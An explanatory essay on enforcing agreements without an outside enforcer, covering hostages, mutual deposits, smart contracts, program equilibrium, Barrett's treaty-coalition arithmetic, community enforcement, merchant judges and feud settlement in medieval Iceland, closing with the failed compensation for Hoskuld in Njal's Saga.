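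The economist David Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* shows how a deposit from one side can give the other side more reason to break an agreement. Suppose a buyer agrees to take a hundred bushels of rice in a month at ten dollars a bushel. If the price falls to eight dollars, he saves $200 by refusing delivery. A $300 deposit paid to the seller would stop him. But if the price rises to twelve dollars, the seller gains $200 by selling to someone else, and keeping the deposit raises that gain to $500. A deposit paid by the seller would likewise increase the buyer's gain from refusing delivery when the price falls.

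Friedman's solution, in *Contracts in Cyberspace* (2001), is for the buyer to hand over something he values but the seller has no use for, such as his eldest son. The seller gains nothing by keeping the boy, so he has no new reason to break the contract, while the buyer has a strong reason to honor it. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983), which Friedman cites, discusses the use of hostages in trade.

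In the valley, a hostage prevents a raid if his family would consider losing him worse than a loss of 2 and the other family believes this. The second condition can be hard to meet. Friedman tells the story of John Marshal, a minor baron who held Newbury Castle during England's twelfth-century civil war. King Stephen agreed to a three-day truce, after which John was to surrender if no relief came, and took John's son William as a hostage. John used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William. The story comes from a biography of William, who became one of the most powerful men in England, so it may be embellished.

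Stephen had overestimated how much the hostage was worth to John. John had also judged correctly that Stephen would not carry out the threat, which no longer served a purpose once the castle was ready for a siege. Schelling regarded uncertainty about how much a hostage is worth to the giver as a principal drawback of exchanging hostages. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to dispel the enemy's suspicion that he secretly dislikes her.

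A hostage who is useless to his captor can still be held for ransom. If his family values him at 10, the captor can demand up to 10 for his return, even if the family kept its word. When each side holds a hostage, each can answer such a demand with one of its own, which is a reason to exchange hostages. Two peoples of Gaul, the Helvetii and the Sequani, did this in 58 BC. According to *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World*, the Helvetii gave hostages to guarantee that they would do no harm while crossing Sequani land, and the Sequani gave hostages to guarantee that they would let them pass. Julius Caesar then used the agreement as a pretext for intervening in Gaul. Parties that exchange hostages don't need a third-party enforcer, but outsiders may still take an interest in the agreement.

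People can serve as hostages without leaving home. Schelling argued that two countries that give up their defences against each other's missiles have in effect exchanged their entire populations as hostages, because each can do as much harm to the other's people as if it held them. He added that this works only if neither side can use a surprise attack to destroy the other's ability to strike back.

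With hostages of either kind, the other party does all four jobs instead of an outsider: it observes, judges, holds the security and decides whether to harm it. That party also has the most reason to judge unfairly, and the only protection against a false accusation is that the hostage is worth little to it.

### Deposits that both sides must release

A deposit can have the same property if neither party can take the other's money. Suppose each family puts 10 into a chest with two locks, and the chest and the money burn unless both families turn their keys by midsummer. A family that falsely claims a raid and refuses to turn its key gains nothing and loses 10.

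*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes two online systems, BitHalo and BitBay, in which software holds a deposit from both the buyer and the seller and returns the deposits only if both confirm that the trade went well. The systems have no other way to settle a dispute.

The arrangement is weaker than it looks, because a real victim also loses 10 by refusing to turn its key. If the victim expects the raider to turn its key, it does better to turn its own. It loses nothing by refusing only if it expects the raider to refuse too, since the chest then burns anyway. The families could agree that both will refuse after a raid, which would deter a raid. But after a raid both would rather save the 20 in the chest, so renegotiation can undo the threat. If they bargain as equals, each gets its 10 back and the raid costs the raider nothing.

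If one family can hold out longer, it can also use the chest for extortion. It can threaten not to turn its key unless the other family pays it 6. The other family loses 10 if it refuses and only 6 if it pays. The extortionist would also lose 10 by carrying out the threat, so it has to make the threat believable, but it can try this whether or not there was a raid. Larger deposits increase both the penalty for a raid and the amount that a stubborn family can extort.

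*Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes an automatic contract for the sale of physical goods, with deposits from both parties. If the price is 100, the seller and the buyer each lock up 200, and half of the buyer's 200 is the payment. The seller then delivers the goods. When the buyer confirms that they have arrived, he can withdraw 100 and the seller 300.

Once the buyer has the goods, failing to confirm delivery costs him 100 and the seller 300. He can offer to confirm in return for a payment. If the two split the 400 in the contract evenly, each gets 200, and the buyer has the goods for nothing. The paper acknowledges that the contract cannot verify delivery and that the buyer may choose not to report it. It proves that the program's logic is correct on the assumption that both parties follow the procedure to the end, so the proof does not rule out extortion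 by a buyer who withholds confirmation.

A time limit can help. An early version of OpenBazaar had none, and according to *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* many buyers failed to release the payment after receiving their goods. If the money goes to the seller automatically after thirty days, a silent buyer loses his leverage. But a seller who has sent nothing would also be paid unless the buyer could object, and somebody would have to judge the objection. The time limit therefore brings back the need for a judge, which the chest had avoided by giving each party a veto.

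### Contracts that software carries out

BitHalo and similar systems rely on a blockchain, a record that many computers jointly keep and update under common rules. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It can receive money and pay it out when its conditions are met, and neither party can stop it alone. The program holds the deposit and collects the penalty.

It can judge a breach only if the evidence reaches it in a form that it can check. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari designed a contract for one case in which this is possible, the sale of a digital file. They use a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The sale runs as follows:

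1. The seller publishes the price and the file's hash and puts down a deposit.
2. The buyer pays the price into the contract and adds a deposit of his own.
3. The seller sends the file in encrypted form, signed with a digital key.
4. The buyer computes the hash of what he received and either accepts the file or complains. To complain, he must submit the seller's signed message to the contract.
5. If he accepts, the seller gets the price and both get their deposits back. If he complains, the contract computes the hash itself. A wrong hash costs the seller his deposit and returns the buyer's money. A correct hash costs the buyer his deposit, and the seller gets the price.

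The contract deducts its running costs from a lost deposit and destroys the rest, so neither party profits from the other's deposit. Economists proposed the same remedy for false accusations between employers and workers, but here the program holds the money, so the parties cannot cancel the remedy by a private deal. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari prove that honest trading is the only outcome in which each party does the best it can at every step, however small the deposits are.

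Their proof treats the buyer's answer as the last move and leaves out bargaining before it. If the price is 100 and each deposit is 10, a buyer who has the file and stays silent loses 10, while the seller loses 110. The buyer could threaten to stay silent here too. They do say that their analysis excludes malicious parties who would accept a loss to harm the other side.

The contract also depends on an earlier judgment, because the buyer has to know the right hash before the sale. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari say that if the buyer lacked this independent verification, the problem would be much harder, if not impossible, to solve without a trusted third party. They suggest selling physical goods in a locked box and treating the key to the lock as the digital file. Somebody must then have made sure that the goods were in the box before anyone computed the hash, which makes that person a judge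 even though no dispute reaches them.

Ethereum, the blockchain on which they planned to run their contract, uses deposits to discipline the operators who maintain it. Each operator, called a validator, locks up a stake. If a validator signs two conflicting versions of the same entry, anyone can submit the pair, and the network destroys some or all of the stake and expels the validator. This penalty is called slashing. The two signatures are complete proof of the offence, so the network can verify it with a fixed calculation and needs no witness or jury.

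A cattle raid leaves no record that a smart contract could check, so if the two families put their deposits into one, somebody would have to report whether a raid took place. Programmers call this reporter an oracle. If a raider's deposit of 3 goes to the victim, the raider would pay the oracle up to 3 to stay silent, and a family that had not been raided would pay up to 3 for a false report. The oracle therefore needs a reputation or a deposit of its own worth more than 3, and somebody has to judge whether its reports are true.

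*Building net-native agreement systems* (Tan and Miller, 2022) describes two ways to handle disputes about outside events. In Kleros and Aragon, a digital jury decides the dispute, but the services can enforce its decision only with money the parties have already put in escrow. Tan and Miller also built a system without a jury, a Twitter bot that records agreements. Each party replies "upheld" or "broken", and if the answers differ, the bot invites the parties to change them. It publishes a result only when the answers match, so a party who won't admit a breach can prevent a result indefinitely.

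Parties can sometimes do without a trusted reporter by tying the payment to something everyone can see. In Schelling's example, a man buying votes in a secret ballot cannot tell how anyone voted, so he has to make payment depend on whether the election is won. The families could likewise make the payment depend on a public count of each herd at midsummer. But wolves and disease also reduce herds, so a family would sometimes lose its deposit even though it had kept the truce.

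Even automatic payment depends on the people who run the network. In 2016 a hacker drained money from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Most of the network's operators then adopted new software that moved the money back. The episode showed that a large enough group of operators can reverse a contract's result. Two parties to a small contract could hardly organise such a change, but a dispute over a very large sum might prompt one.

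### Promises that read each other

Deposits and hostages punish a breach afterwards. In a program equilibrium, an idea Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each party instead hands its decision to a computer program that can read the other party's program before it acts. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

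Suppose each family submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the truce. Otherwise, raid." When both submit it, both keep the truce and get 3. If one family submits anything else, the other family's program raids, and the first family can get at most 1. So neither gains by changing its program, even though they will never meet again and nobody holds a deposit.

Comparing texts is crude, because an extra space in one program would start a raid. A program called FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable,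 it is true", then it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it is provable, each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so the statement is true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate.

The two parties could also make such conditional commitments without computers, by publicly binding themselves to rules that refer to each other's rules. The wording matters because if each family commits to keep the truce exactly when the other does, the rules are satisfied whether both keep it or both break it, so the rules alone do not determine which happens. Programs do not solve the problem of too many possible agreements either. According to Lin and colleagues, they can sustain any achievable division of the gains that gives each party at least what it could secure alone. Two programs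 that always raid are also stable.

No general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do, and proofs about complicated programs are hard to find. Lin and colleagues propose that language models instead read the code and judge its meaning approximately. In their tests, models read an opponent's program, improved their own in response, and did well in several simple coordination games and a game where players gather food together. Players in those games mostly want the same thing, so the results are weak evidence about a prisoner's dilemma, where a party could gain by writing a program that looks cooperative to the model reading it but raids anyway.

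A party could also show one program and run another. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists incomplete inspection and code that changes after inspection among the difficulties of program equilibrium. It also cites Kalai and colleagues (2010), who studied conditional commitments, for the point that a commitment has value only if the other parties believe it.

Secure hardware can answer part of this objection. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside it. It can send outsiders a signed statement of which code it is running. Intel, AMD and ARM make versions of it, and Schlegel and Sun report that the version in Nvidia's Hopper chips, which run AI models, slows them by no more than 7 per cent. But researchers have broken into such environments by studying the timing and pattern of a processor's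 memory use. With this hardware, the parties no longer need someone to observe each other's conduct or collect a fine, but they have to trust the maker of the chip.

The hardware can guarantee only what happens inside it. If the agreement concerns a payment, the program can make the payment itself, so its code determines the outcome. But in an agreement about cattle, the families' programs may both choose peace while one family's riders still set out to raid the other's pasture.

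## Agreements among many parties: who punishes and who bears the cost

In a truce between two families, only the victim of a raid can punish the raider. If ten families make a truce, nine of them can punish a raider, which ought to deter raids more strongly. But each of the nine would rather leave the punishing to the others, and if they punish by ending the truce, families that kept it lose their peace too.

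Suppose it takes three families to drive off a raider's herd, and each of the three loses 0.5 by going. All nine families are safer if raiders expect this, but each hopes three others will go, so perhaps nobody does. Economists call this free-riding: enjoying a benefit while others bear the loss of providing it. The families could agree to punish anyone who stays at home, but each would rather leave the punishing to others too.

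### Why only four of ten sign

The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem for treaties between countries. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) treats the lack of a third-party enforcer as the essential feature of environmental treaties. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) works out a linear version of the problem that needs only simple arithmetic and applies equally well to ten families sharing a pasture.

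A family that limits its grazing gives up 1 a year, and the better grass is worth 0.3 a year to every family, including itself. A family therefore loses 0.7 a year by limiting its grazing, whatever the others do. But if all ten families limit their grazing, each gains 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 a year.

| Families that hold back | Each of them gets | Each other family gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
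| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – |

In Barrett's model, each family first decides on its own whether to sign an agreement. The signatories then choose together whatever is best for them as a group, and Barrett assumes they keep their word. The other families graze freely.

Three signatories would each lose 0.1 by holding back, so they graze freely, but four would each gain 0.2, so they hold back. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would go back to grazing freely and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.2 to 0. A fifth family would get 0.5 by signing, but it gets 1.2 by staying out while the four hold back. If it had already signed, it would want to leave, because the other four would still gain by holding back and so would continue.

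In general, if one party's restraint costs it c and gives every party b, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number above c/b. Here c/b is 3.33, so four families sign. The ten families together gain 8 a year from the agreement, compared with 20 if all of them held back. The six outsiders do better than the four signatories, so every family would rather be an outsider. Barrett notes that if the parties decided in turn, the earlier ones would refuse and leave the last few to sign. In the pasture, the first six families would refuse.

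The same formula implies that fewer parties sign when they have more to gain:

| Benefit to each family when one holds back | Families that sign | Total yearly gain if all ten hold back | Total yearly gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 50 | 10 |

There is therefore no fixed number of parties above which an agreement must fail. In one of Barrett's examples, a country's restraint lowers its own payoff by 149 and adds 1 to every country's payoff. An agreement among 150 countries holds in this example because it works only if all of them take part.

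The result depends on how far ahead the parties look. Barrett assumes that a party thinking of leaving expects the others to stay. Suppose instead that eight families have signed, each getting 1.4, and one considers what would happen if it left. The other seven would get only 1.1 each, and more would leave until only four remained. The first to leave would then get 1.2, less than the 1.4 it gets by staying, so it stays. By this reasoning, an agreement among eight families could last, but one among ten could not, because two could leave and count on the other eight to stay.

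### Why the ten can't simply threaten to stop

All ten families would hold back if each believed that a single breach would end the agreement for good. A family that broke it would gain 0.7 at once and lose 2 in every later year, so the threat would work whenever δ was above about 0.26. But if one family broke the agreement, the other nine would each get 1.7 by carrying on without it and nothing by stopping, so a family that expects them to carry on can leave and get 2.7.

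Barrett also considered a milder punishment, in which the breaker holds back for a period while everyone else does as they like. Each punisher then gets 0.3 that year. In a group of four, forgiving the breach would give each of them only 0.2, so they prefer to punish. Forgiving is worth 0.5 in a group of five and 2 in a group of ten, so these groups would renegotiate and forgive. The limit is again four members. Having only a few families punish does not help either, because the rest suffer from the extra grazing and would rather forgive.

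A penalty clause therefore works only if a family would lose more by refusing to pay the fine than by paying it. In the group of four at δ = 0.9, any fine between about 0.8 and 2 would work, because a family that refused to pay would lose 0.2 a year once the agreement collapsed. In a group of ten, a family that expected the other nine to carry on without it would pay no fine at all, because it would be better off outside the agreement.

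Many treaties take effect only after a set number of parties join. If the pasture agreement required all ten signatures, a family that refused would get 0 instead of 2. But the other nine would then do better to delete the clause and go ahead. A threshold of four does not have this weakness, because three families gain nothing by going ahead. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environment*, modelled countries that choose the threshold themselves and found that some of them form an agreement with a binding threshold.

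Lawyers and political scientists who study treaties have argued more about compliance than about membership. States mostly keep the treaties they sign, so some scholars conclude that treaties don't need sanctions. Others reply that states promise little more than they would have done anyway. Barrett's model has only four signatories out of ten, even with perfect compliance. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, adds that a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter breaches without further penalties, since the worst a member can do is behave as if it had never signed. This holds only if the others can see a breach as easily as a withdrawal, because a family that secretly grazes at night keeps the benefits of membership.

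The families have a stronger threat if they can withhold something an outsider wants. Suppose they also trade with one another, and an outsider loses 0.1 a year for each signatory that refuses to trade with it, while the signatory loses nothing by refusing. Once eight families have signed, the ninth would lose 0.8 in trade by staying out, which is more than the 0.7 it would lose by holding back, so it joins. The tenth then has even more reason to join. With only four signatories, an outsider would lose just 0.4 in trade, so it stays out. The sanction can therefore keep all ten families in the agreement, but it can't get them to join one at a time starting from a few signatories.

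The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, restricts trade in those chemicals with countries that have not joined. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, which worked, according to Barrett. He argues that the threat of restrictions was credible mainly because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty, so members had their own reason to restrict the trade. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no such sanction against non-members.

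### Outsiders who refuse to deal with a cheat

Merchants deal with one partner at a time, which makes it easier to exclude a cheat, but a cheated merchant may never meet the cheat again. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed that cheating can still be unprofitable if the cheat's next partner punishes it.

Suppose each family in the valley has a different neighbour every year. Under the rule, a family that raids without cause must leave its herds unguarded the next year, and its new neighbour raids them. This deters raids if δ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as in the two-family truce, where the victim did the punishing. The new neighbour has no reason to free-ride, because it gets 5 by punishing the raider and only 3 by leaving it alone. If punishing means giving something up, as when a merchant has to turn down a profitable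 deal with a cheat, the others must also treat anyone who deals with the cheat as a cheat.

Economists call this community enforcement, which Michihiro Kandori analysed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). It requires a good deal of information, because a family that learns of a neighbour's raid must also know whether it was a crime or a punishment for an earlier one. Milgrom and colleagues cite Kandori's finding that players need to know at least two periods of each partner's history.

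If traders know only what has happened to them, the rule can fail completely. Milgrom and colleagues proved that everyone cheats if no two traders ever meet twice and nothing a trader does can affect its later partners. Kandori found that honesty can survive in some smaller communities if anyone who has been cheated starts cheating everyone else. The cheating would eventually spread back to whoever began it, and fear of this can keep everyone honest. Milgrom and colleagues note that Kandori called such a system "brittle", because even a minor disturbance can end honest trade.

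The best-known historical example, the Maghribi traders, is disputed. They were Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and relied on agents in distant ports to handle their goods. Drawing largely on letters preserved in Cairo, Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that members would not hire an agent who had cheated any other member. In 2012 the historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie replied that Greif's examples did not show a collective boycott and that the traders used courts to enforce their agreements. Greif answered that lawsuits between merchants and agents were rare and that his critics had misread the evidence. An agent's reputation could matter on either account, but they disagree about whether merchants who had lost nothing themselves joined in the punishment.

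### A judge who can't compel anyone

In a large community, merchants can't follow everyone's history. Milgrom and colleagues proposed that a judge could solve this problem by keeping records, even with no power to make anyone pay. In their model, each deal goes through these steps:

1. Each trader pays the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, and each deals honestly or cheats.
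3. A trader who has been cheated can complain, at some expense, but only if he paid the fee in step 1.
4. The judge establishes what happened and awards damages to an honest victim.
5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. The judge records any refusal, and future partners who ask will learn of it.

Everyone refuses to deal honestly with a trader who has an unpaid judgment. Once he pays, he can trade as before, however often he has cheated. Future partners therefore need to know only whether he owes anything.

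Each step also gives traders a selfish reason to do what the community needs. They pay the fee because a trader who hasn't paid it cannot complain, so his partner will cheat him. Victims complain because the award covers their expenses, and cheats pay the award because they want to keep trading.

Let an honest deal be worth 1 to each trader, cheating an honest partner be worth α, and the fee be Q. If J is what a judgment costs the cheat, it must satisfy

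α − 1 ≤ J ≤ (1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ).

The judgment must be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating but no larger than the value of future trade. The upper limit is again the payable fine, less the cost of keeping informed. For the two families at δ = 0.9, a fine due at the end of the year could be as large as 18. If each family also had to pay 0.2 a year for information, the limit would fall to 16.2.

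The system can keep traders honest even when they have strong incentives to cheat. In one of the paper's examples, cheating brings in seven times as much as an honest deal, the fee takes a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim. Traders still deal honestly if δ is at least 0.9.

The model assumes that the judge always learns the truth and, in its basic form, that he is honest. Milgrom and colleagues then considered a judge who threatens to report a false debt unless a trader pays a bribe. A trader who expects one payment to lead to more demands does better to refuse, and the judge loses a fee. They thought it would be harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a real debt, because the cheat can pay him out of what he will make from his next victim.

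The model was inspired partly by the Champagne fairs, which were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues themselves report that the fairs controlled entry and exit and jailed merchants caught cheating. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that a judge without force sustained trade, though Milgrom and colleagues' argument that one could does not depend on them.

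### Coordinating punishment and inflicting it

The judge in this model does two of the four jobs. He judges breaches and observes conduct, though only by recording who has paid. He doesn't hold a deposit or collect the penalty. The traders make his rulings effective by refusing to deal with anyone who ignores them. Such a judge needs traders to believe that other traders will follow his rulings too, whereas an enforcer such as a bailiff needs enough strength to overcome the breaker. If two judges kept conflicting lists, a cheat could trade with the people who relied on the more favourable one.

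The World Trade Organization (WTO) works partly in this way. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes a dispute that began when the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002. WTO panels found that the tariffs broke the rules, but the United States kept them. The rules then allowed the European Union to impose its own tariffs, and it chose politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in presidential elections. The United States withdrew its tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The WTO left the punishment to an injured party with its own reason to act, which reduces free-riding. Because of the ruling, other members also knew that the European tariffs would be a permitted response and not a second breach.

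An arbitrator can be useful even without a community to carry out the punishment. Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden (2020) argue in *Arbitration in Anarchy* that such an arbitrator needs both sides to agree to a hearing, the loser to prefer the ruling to a fight, and some reward for her work. She has to estimate what each side could win by fighting, because a ruling that gives a strong party much less than that will fail, even if it is just. The paper opens with a scene from the *Iliad* in which two men argue before the city's elders over the blood-price for a murdered man. Those elders do have a community's help, since the crowd around the two men discourages the loser from ignoring the decision.

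Arbitration also has a drawback in their model, where parties can spend resources to become strong before a dispute begins. More parties do so when arbitration is available, because the stronger party does better in arbitration and can avoid the losses of a fight. It is unclear from the model whether fights become more or less common overall.

An experiment gives some evidence that coordinating penalties helps groups conserve a shared pool of resources. According to *Learning from regulatory failure*, 96 per cent of the groups agreed on a plan to conserve the pool, but only about a third set up penalties. By the last round in which members could talk, groups that coordinated their penalties had conserved more than groups whose members punished independently or not at all. Only nine groups coordinated, and because they chose to, they may have been more cooperative from the start.

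### When the breaker no longer needs the group

Exclusion deters members from breaking an agreement only if they will still want what the group provides. It won't deter a merchant on his last voyage, and it may not deter a younger one who can trade elsewhere. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that smaller fairs had trouble competing with the Champagne fairs because a merchant could cheat at a smaller fair without losing his right to trade at Champagne.

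A breach can also leave the breaker with less need for the other parties. Suppose a raid brings in so much breeding stock that the raider would get 2.8 a year without the truce instead of 1. At δ = 0.9, the largest fine it would pay falls from 20 to 2, which is less than the 2.2 needed to deter even an ordinary raid. If the raider can live nearly as well without the other families, it makes no difference how many of them refuse to deal with it or how accurately a judge records what it owes.

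A party that is strong enough can ignore a judge from the start. When the Philippines took its dispute with China over the South China Sea to an international tribunal, China refused to take part, and the tribunal ruled for the Philippines. Ferejohn and colleagues note that China had been building installations there, and they took its continued willingness to fight as a sign that the ruling would not be effective. A deposit paid before any breach would give such a party something to lose, unless it is also strong enough to take the deposit back from whoever holds it.

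## Feud settlements where no state enforced them: Iceland and the Anglo-Scottish border

Medieval Iceland, which historians call the Icelandic Commonwealth, had a body of law, regional courts and a yearly assembly called the Althing, but no army or police. It lasted from about 930 until its people submitted to the king of Norway in 1262–64. *Viking Age Iceland* (Byock 2024) describes how Icelanders, living without a king, developed courts and legal procedures to limit blood feud. Judges could not compel anyone, so the winner of a case had to carry out the ruling himself, with whatever friends he could gather.

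### From a killing to a settlement

After a killing, matters could go through these steps:

1. The killer announced what he had done at a nearby farm. If he kept silent, people regarded the killing as murder, which was more shameful.
2. The dead man's closest kinsmen gained a claim against the killer. They could pursue it themselves or hand it to someone else.
3. They chose between taking vengeance, suing and agreeing to arbitration.
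4. If they sued, they gave public notice at the Althing. A panel of nine neighbours stated whether the accused was guilty, and judges gave a ruling.
5. If the two sides preferred to settle, they shook hands on it and named arbitrators, who usually fixed a sum of money.
6. The killer's side paid, and each side gave the other pledges of peace.

Families switched between these options. The legal historian William Ian Miller, in *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking*, treats vengeance, law and peacemaking as inseparable parts of feuding. For example, a lawsuit could push a killer into arbitration, and the threat of vengeance could make him pay. Byock adds that advocates and arbitrators tended to calm the parties by taking over the quarrel.

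The wording of the peace pledges survives in Grágás, the collection of Commonwealth law, and in some of the sagas, the prose narratives that Icelanders wrote about their ancestors. The speaker declares the two sides reconciled and says that if they quarrel again, they must settle with money, not spears. Anyone who rejects the settlement altogether and breaks the peace becomes an outcast, whom people must drive away like a wolf.

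Courts also used exclusion. Their heaviest sentence was full outlawry, which let anyone kill the outlaw without owing compensation. In Project Gutenberg's *The Story of Burnt Njal*, George Dasent's translation of *Njal's Saga*, a prosecutor giving notice of one such lawsuit demands that nobody feed, transport, help or shelter the accused. Under the notice, the accused would lose half of his property to the prosecutor and half to the men of his Quarter, one of the four regions of the country. The Quarter's share reduced free-riding by giving neighbours who had lost nothing a reason to support the sentence.

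Outlawry also raised the largest fine a killer would pay. In the truce between the two families in the valley, a family that refuses to pay can still get 1 a year by raiding. If its neighbours could hunt it down and its yearly payoff fell to 0, the largest fine it would pay at δ = 0.9 would rise from 20 to 30. But outlawry depended on people to hunt the outlaw. When Gunnar, a famous fighter in the same saga, stays home despite an award sending him abroad for three years, his enemies have to gather a large party to kill him.

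### Selling a claim, and letting one side name the sum

A poor farmer could rarely make a powerful man pay, but he could give or sell his claim to someone stronger, as David Friedman pointed out in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979).

Suppose a court awards a farmer 3 against a raider who gained 2, but the farmer has only a one in ten chance of making the raider pay. The claim is then worth 0.3 to the farmer, and the raid is still profitable. A chieftain with many armed followers has an eight in ten chance of collecting, so the same claim is worth 2.4 to him. Both gain if the farmer sells him the claim for any price between 0.3 and 2.4. A raider who anticipates this sale expects to pay 2.4 on average, which is more than the 2 he would gain, so he is better off not raiding.

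Friedman also argued that a rich offender could not simply fight off whoever bought the claim, because injuring his pursuers would be a new offence, and each new offence would bring more people into the coalition against him. He calculated that even in the Commonwealth's last half-century, which Icelanders themselves considered intolerably violent, the rate of killing was about the same as the US murder rate in the 1970s. His figure depends on narrative sources, whose writers may have missed many deaths.

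The trade in claims had a drawback, because a farmer with only one chieftain to turn to might get little more than 0.3, while the chieftain gained wealth and influence. By the thirteenth century a few families had acquired most of the chieftaincies and were fighting one another for control of the country. The fighting ended only when Iceland submitted to Norway. Friedman's case is stronger for the earlier centuries, when a farmer could more easily choose among rival chieftains. Gogłoza's *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* also describes a society in which private people made, judged and enforced the law, but criticises how modern anarchists have interpreted it.

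Sometimes one party let the other set his own award, a practice called self-judgment. The opponent could still fight instead of paying, so a judge who wanted the money had to keep his demand low enough that his opponent would rather pay. Among friends, self-judgment was also a mark of respect, and a man who abused it lost honour.

An earlier episode in *Njal's Saga* shows the practice working well. Gunnar and the lawyer Njal are close friends, but their wives quarrel and take turns having men from each other's households killed. After the first killing, Gunnar lets Njal name the sum, and Njal asks for twelve ounces of silver. After the second, Njal lets Gunnar name the sum and pays him with the same silver. The payments keep the two men at peace, but they don't stop the killings, because the wives don't care about saving their husbands' money.

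### The silver for Hoskuld

The settlement that fails most disastrously in *Njal's Saga* concerns the killing of Hoskuld Thrainsson, Njal's foster son. Njal's own sons and a schemer named Mord killed him. Hoskuld's uncles sued at the Althing with the support of Flosi, a powerful chieftain and the uncle of Hoskuld's widow.

The lawsuit failed on a technicality. Mord had given the formal notice of the suit, but he had himself wounded Hoskuld, so the defence argued that the notice was void. Njal still asked for arbitration, saying that he would rather have lost all his sons than Hoskuld. Flosi agreed only when his father-in-law, Hall, called in an old favour. Each side named six arbitrators, and Njal, on behalf of himself and his sons, shook hands with Flosi on accepting whatever the twelve decided.

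One of the arbitrators, the chieftain Snorri, argued against outlawry or banishment. People often failed to carry out such sentences, he said, and this had led to more killings and broken settlements. He proposed six hundred in silver, three times the usual compensation, so that no killing in Iceland would ever have drawn more compensation than Hoskuld's. He also wanted the whole sum paid immediately, at the Althing.

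Njal's family could not raise that much, so the arbitrators promised to pay half themselves and asked the crowd for gifts. Njal's sons and his son-in-law Kari put in a hundred, Njal put in another hundred, and other men at the assembly supplied the rest. Snorri had insisted on immediate payment, so all the silver was already in a heap before the crowd and no official was needed to collect it later.

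But the killers' family had contributed only a third of it. Sharing makes it possible to pay a large fine, but the killer loses less and so has less to fear, unless his kinsmen punish him for what he has cost them. Somali clans share compensation in a more organised way. Leeson and Coyne, in *Conflict-Inhibiting Norms*, describe "diya-paying groups" of several hundred to several thousand people who agree by contract to pay and receive blood compensation together.

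The two sides had only to exchange pledges of peace. Njal placed a silk scarf and a pair of boots on top of the heap of silver. Flosi came to inspect the silver and praised it. Then he held up the scarf and asked, laughing, who had given it, but nobody answered. When Njal's son Skarphedin asked who he thought had given it, Flosi said it must have been Njal, who had no beard, so many people could not tell whether he was a man or a woman. Skarphedin took the scarf back and threw Flosi a pair of blue breeches, saying he would need them more, since a goblin was said to turn him into a woman every ninth night. Flosi kicked the money away and said that he would not touch a penny of it, and that either Hoskuld would go uncompensated or his kinsmen would avenge him.

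The arbitrators had planned for a failure to pay, but not for the creditor, Flosi, refusing the payment. He had shaken hands on the award too, yet nobody could make him take the silver. None of it was his own, so he had no silver to lose by refusing. After he left, the donors refused to take back their gifts, and two of the arbitrators kept the silver until the next Althing.

The exchange of insults may have triggered the settlement's failure without being the underlying cause. Hoskuld's widow had already urged Flosi to take vengeance, and Skarphedin smiled scornfully while the others thanked the arbitrators. Neither had agreed to the settlement, and both could help wreck it. Once Skarphedin had mocked Flosi in public, Flosi would also have looked like a coward if he took the money, and no amount of silver could easily make up for that loss of honour.

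### A penalty for leaving the feud

Flosi then gathered 120 men, and they swore to see the quarrel through. They agreed with a handshake that anyone who left early would forfeit his life and land. One of them, Ingjald, soon regretted his oath, because Njal had saved him from outlawry three times. He stayed at home and had a warning sent to Njal.

The rest surrounded Njal's house and set fire to it. Njal asked Flosi whether he would accept a settlement from his sons, and Flosi refused. Flosi let the women, children and servants leave and offered to let Njal and his wife go too, but they chose to stay and died in the fire. Flosi killed one of Njal's sons as he tried to escape, and the others died in the fire. Kari jumped from the roof and got away.

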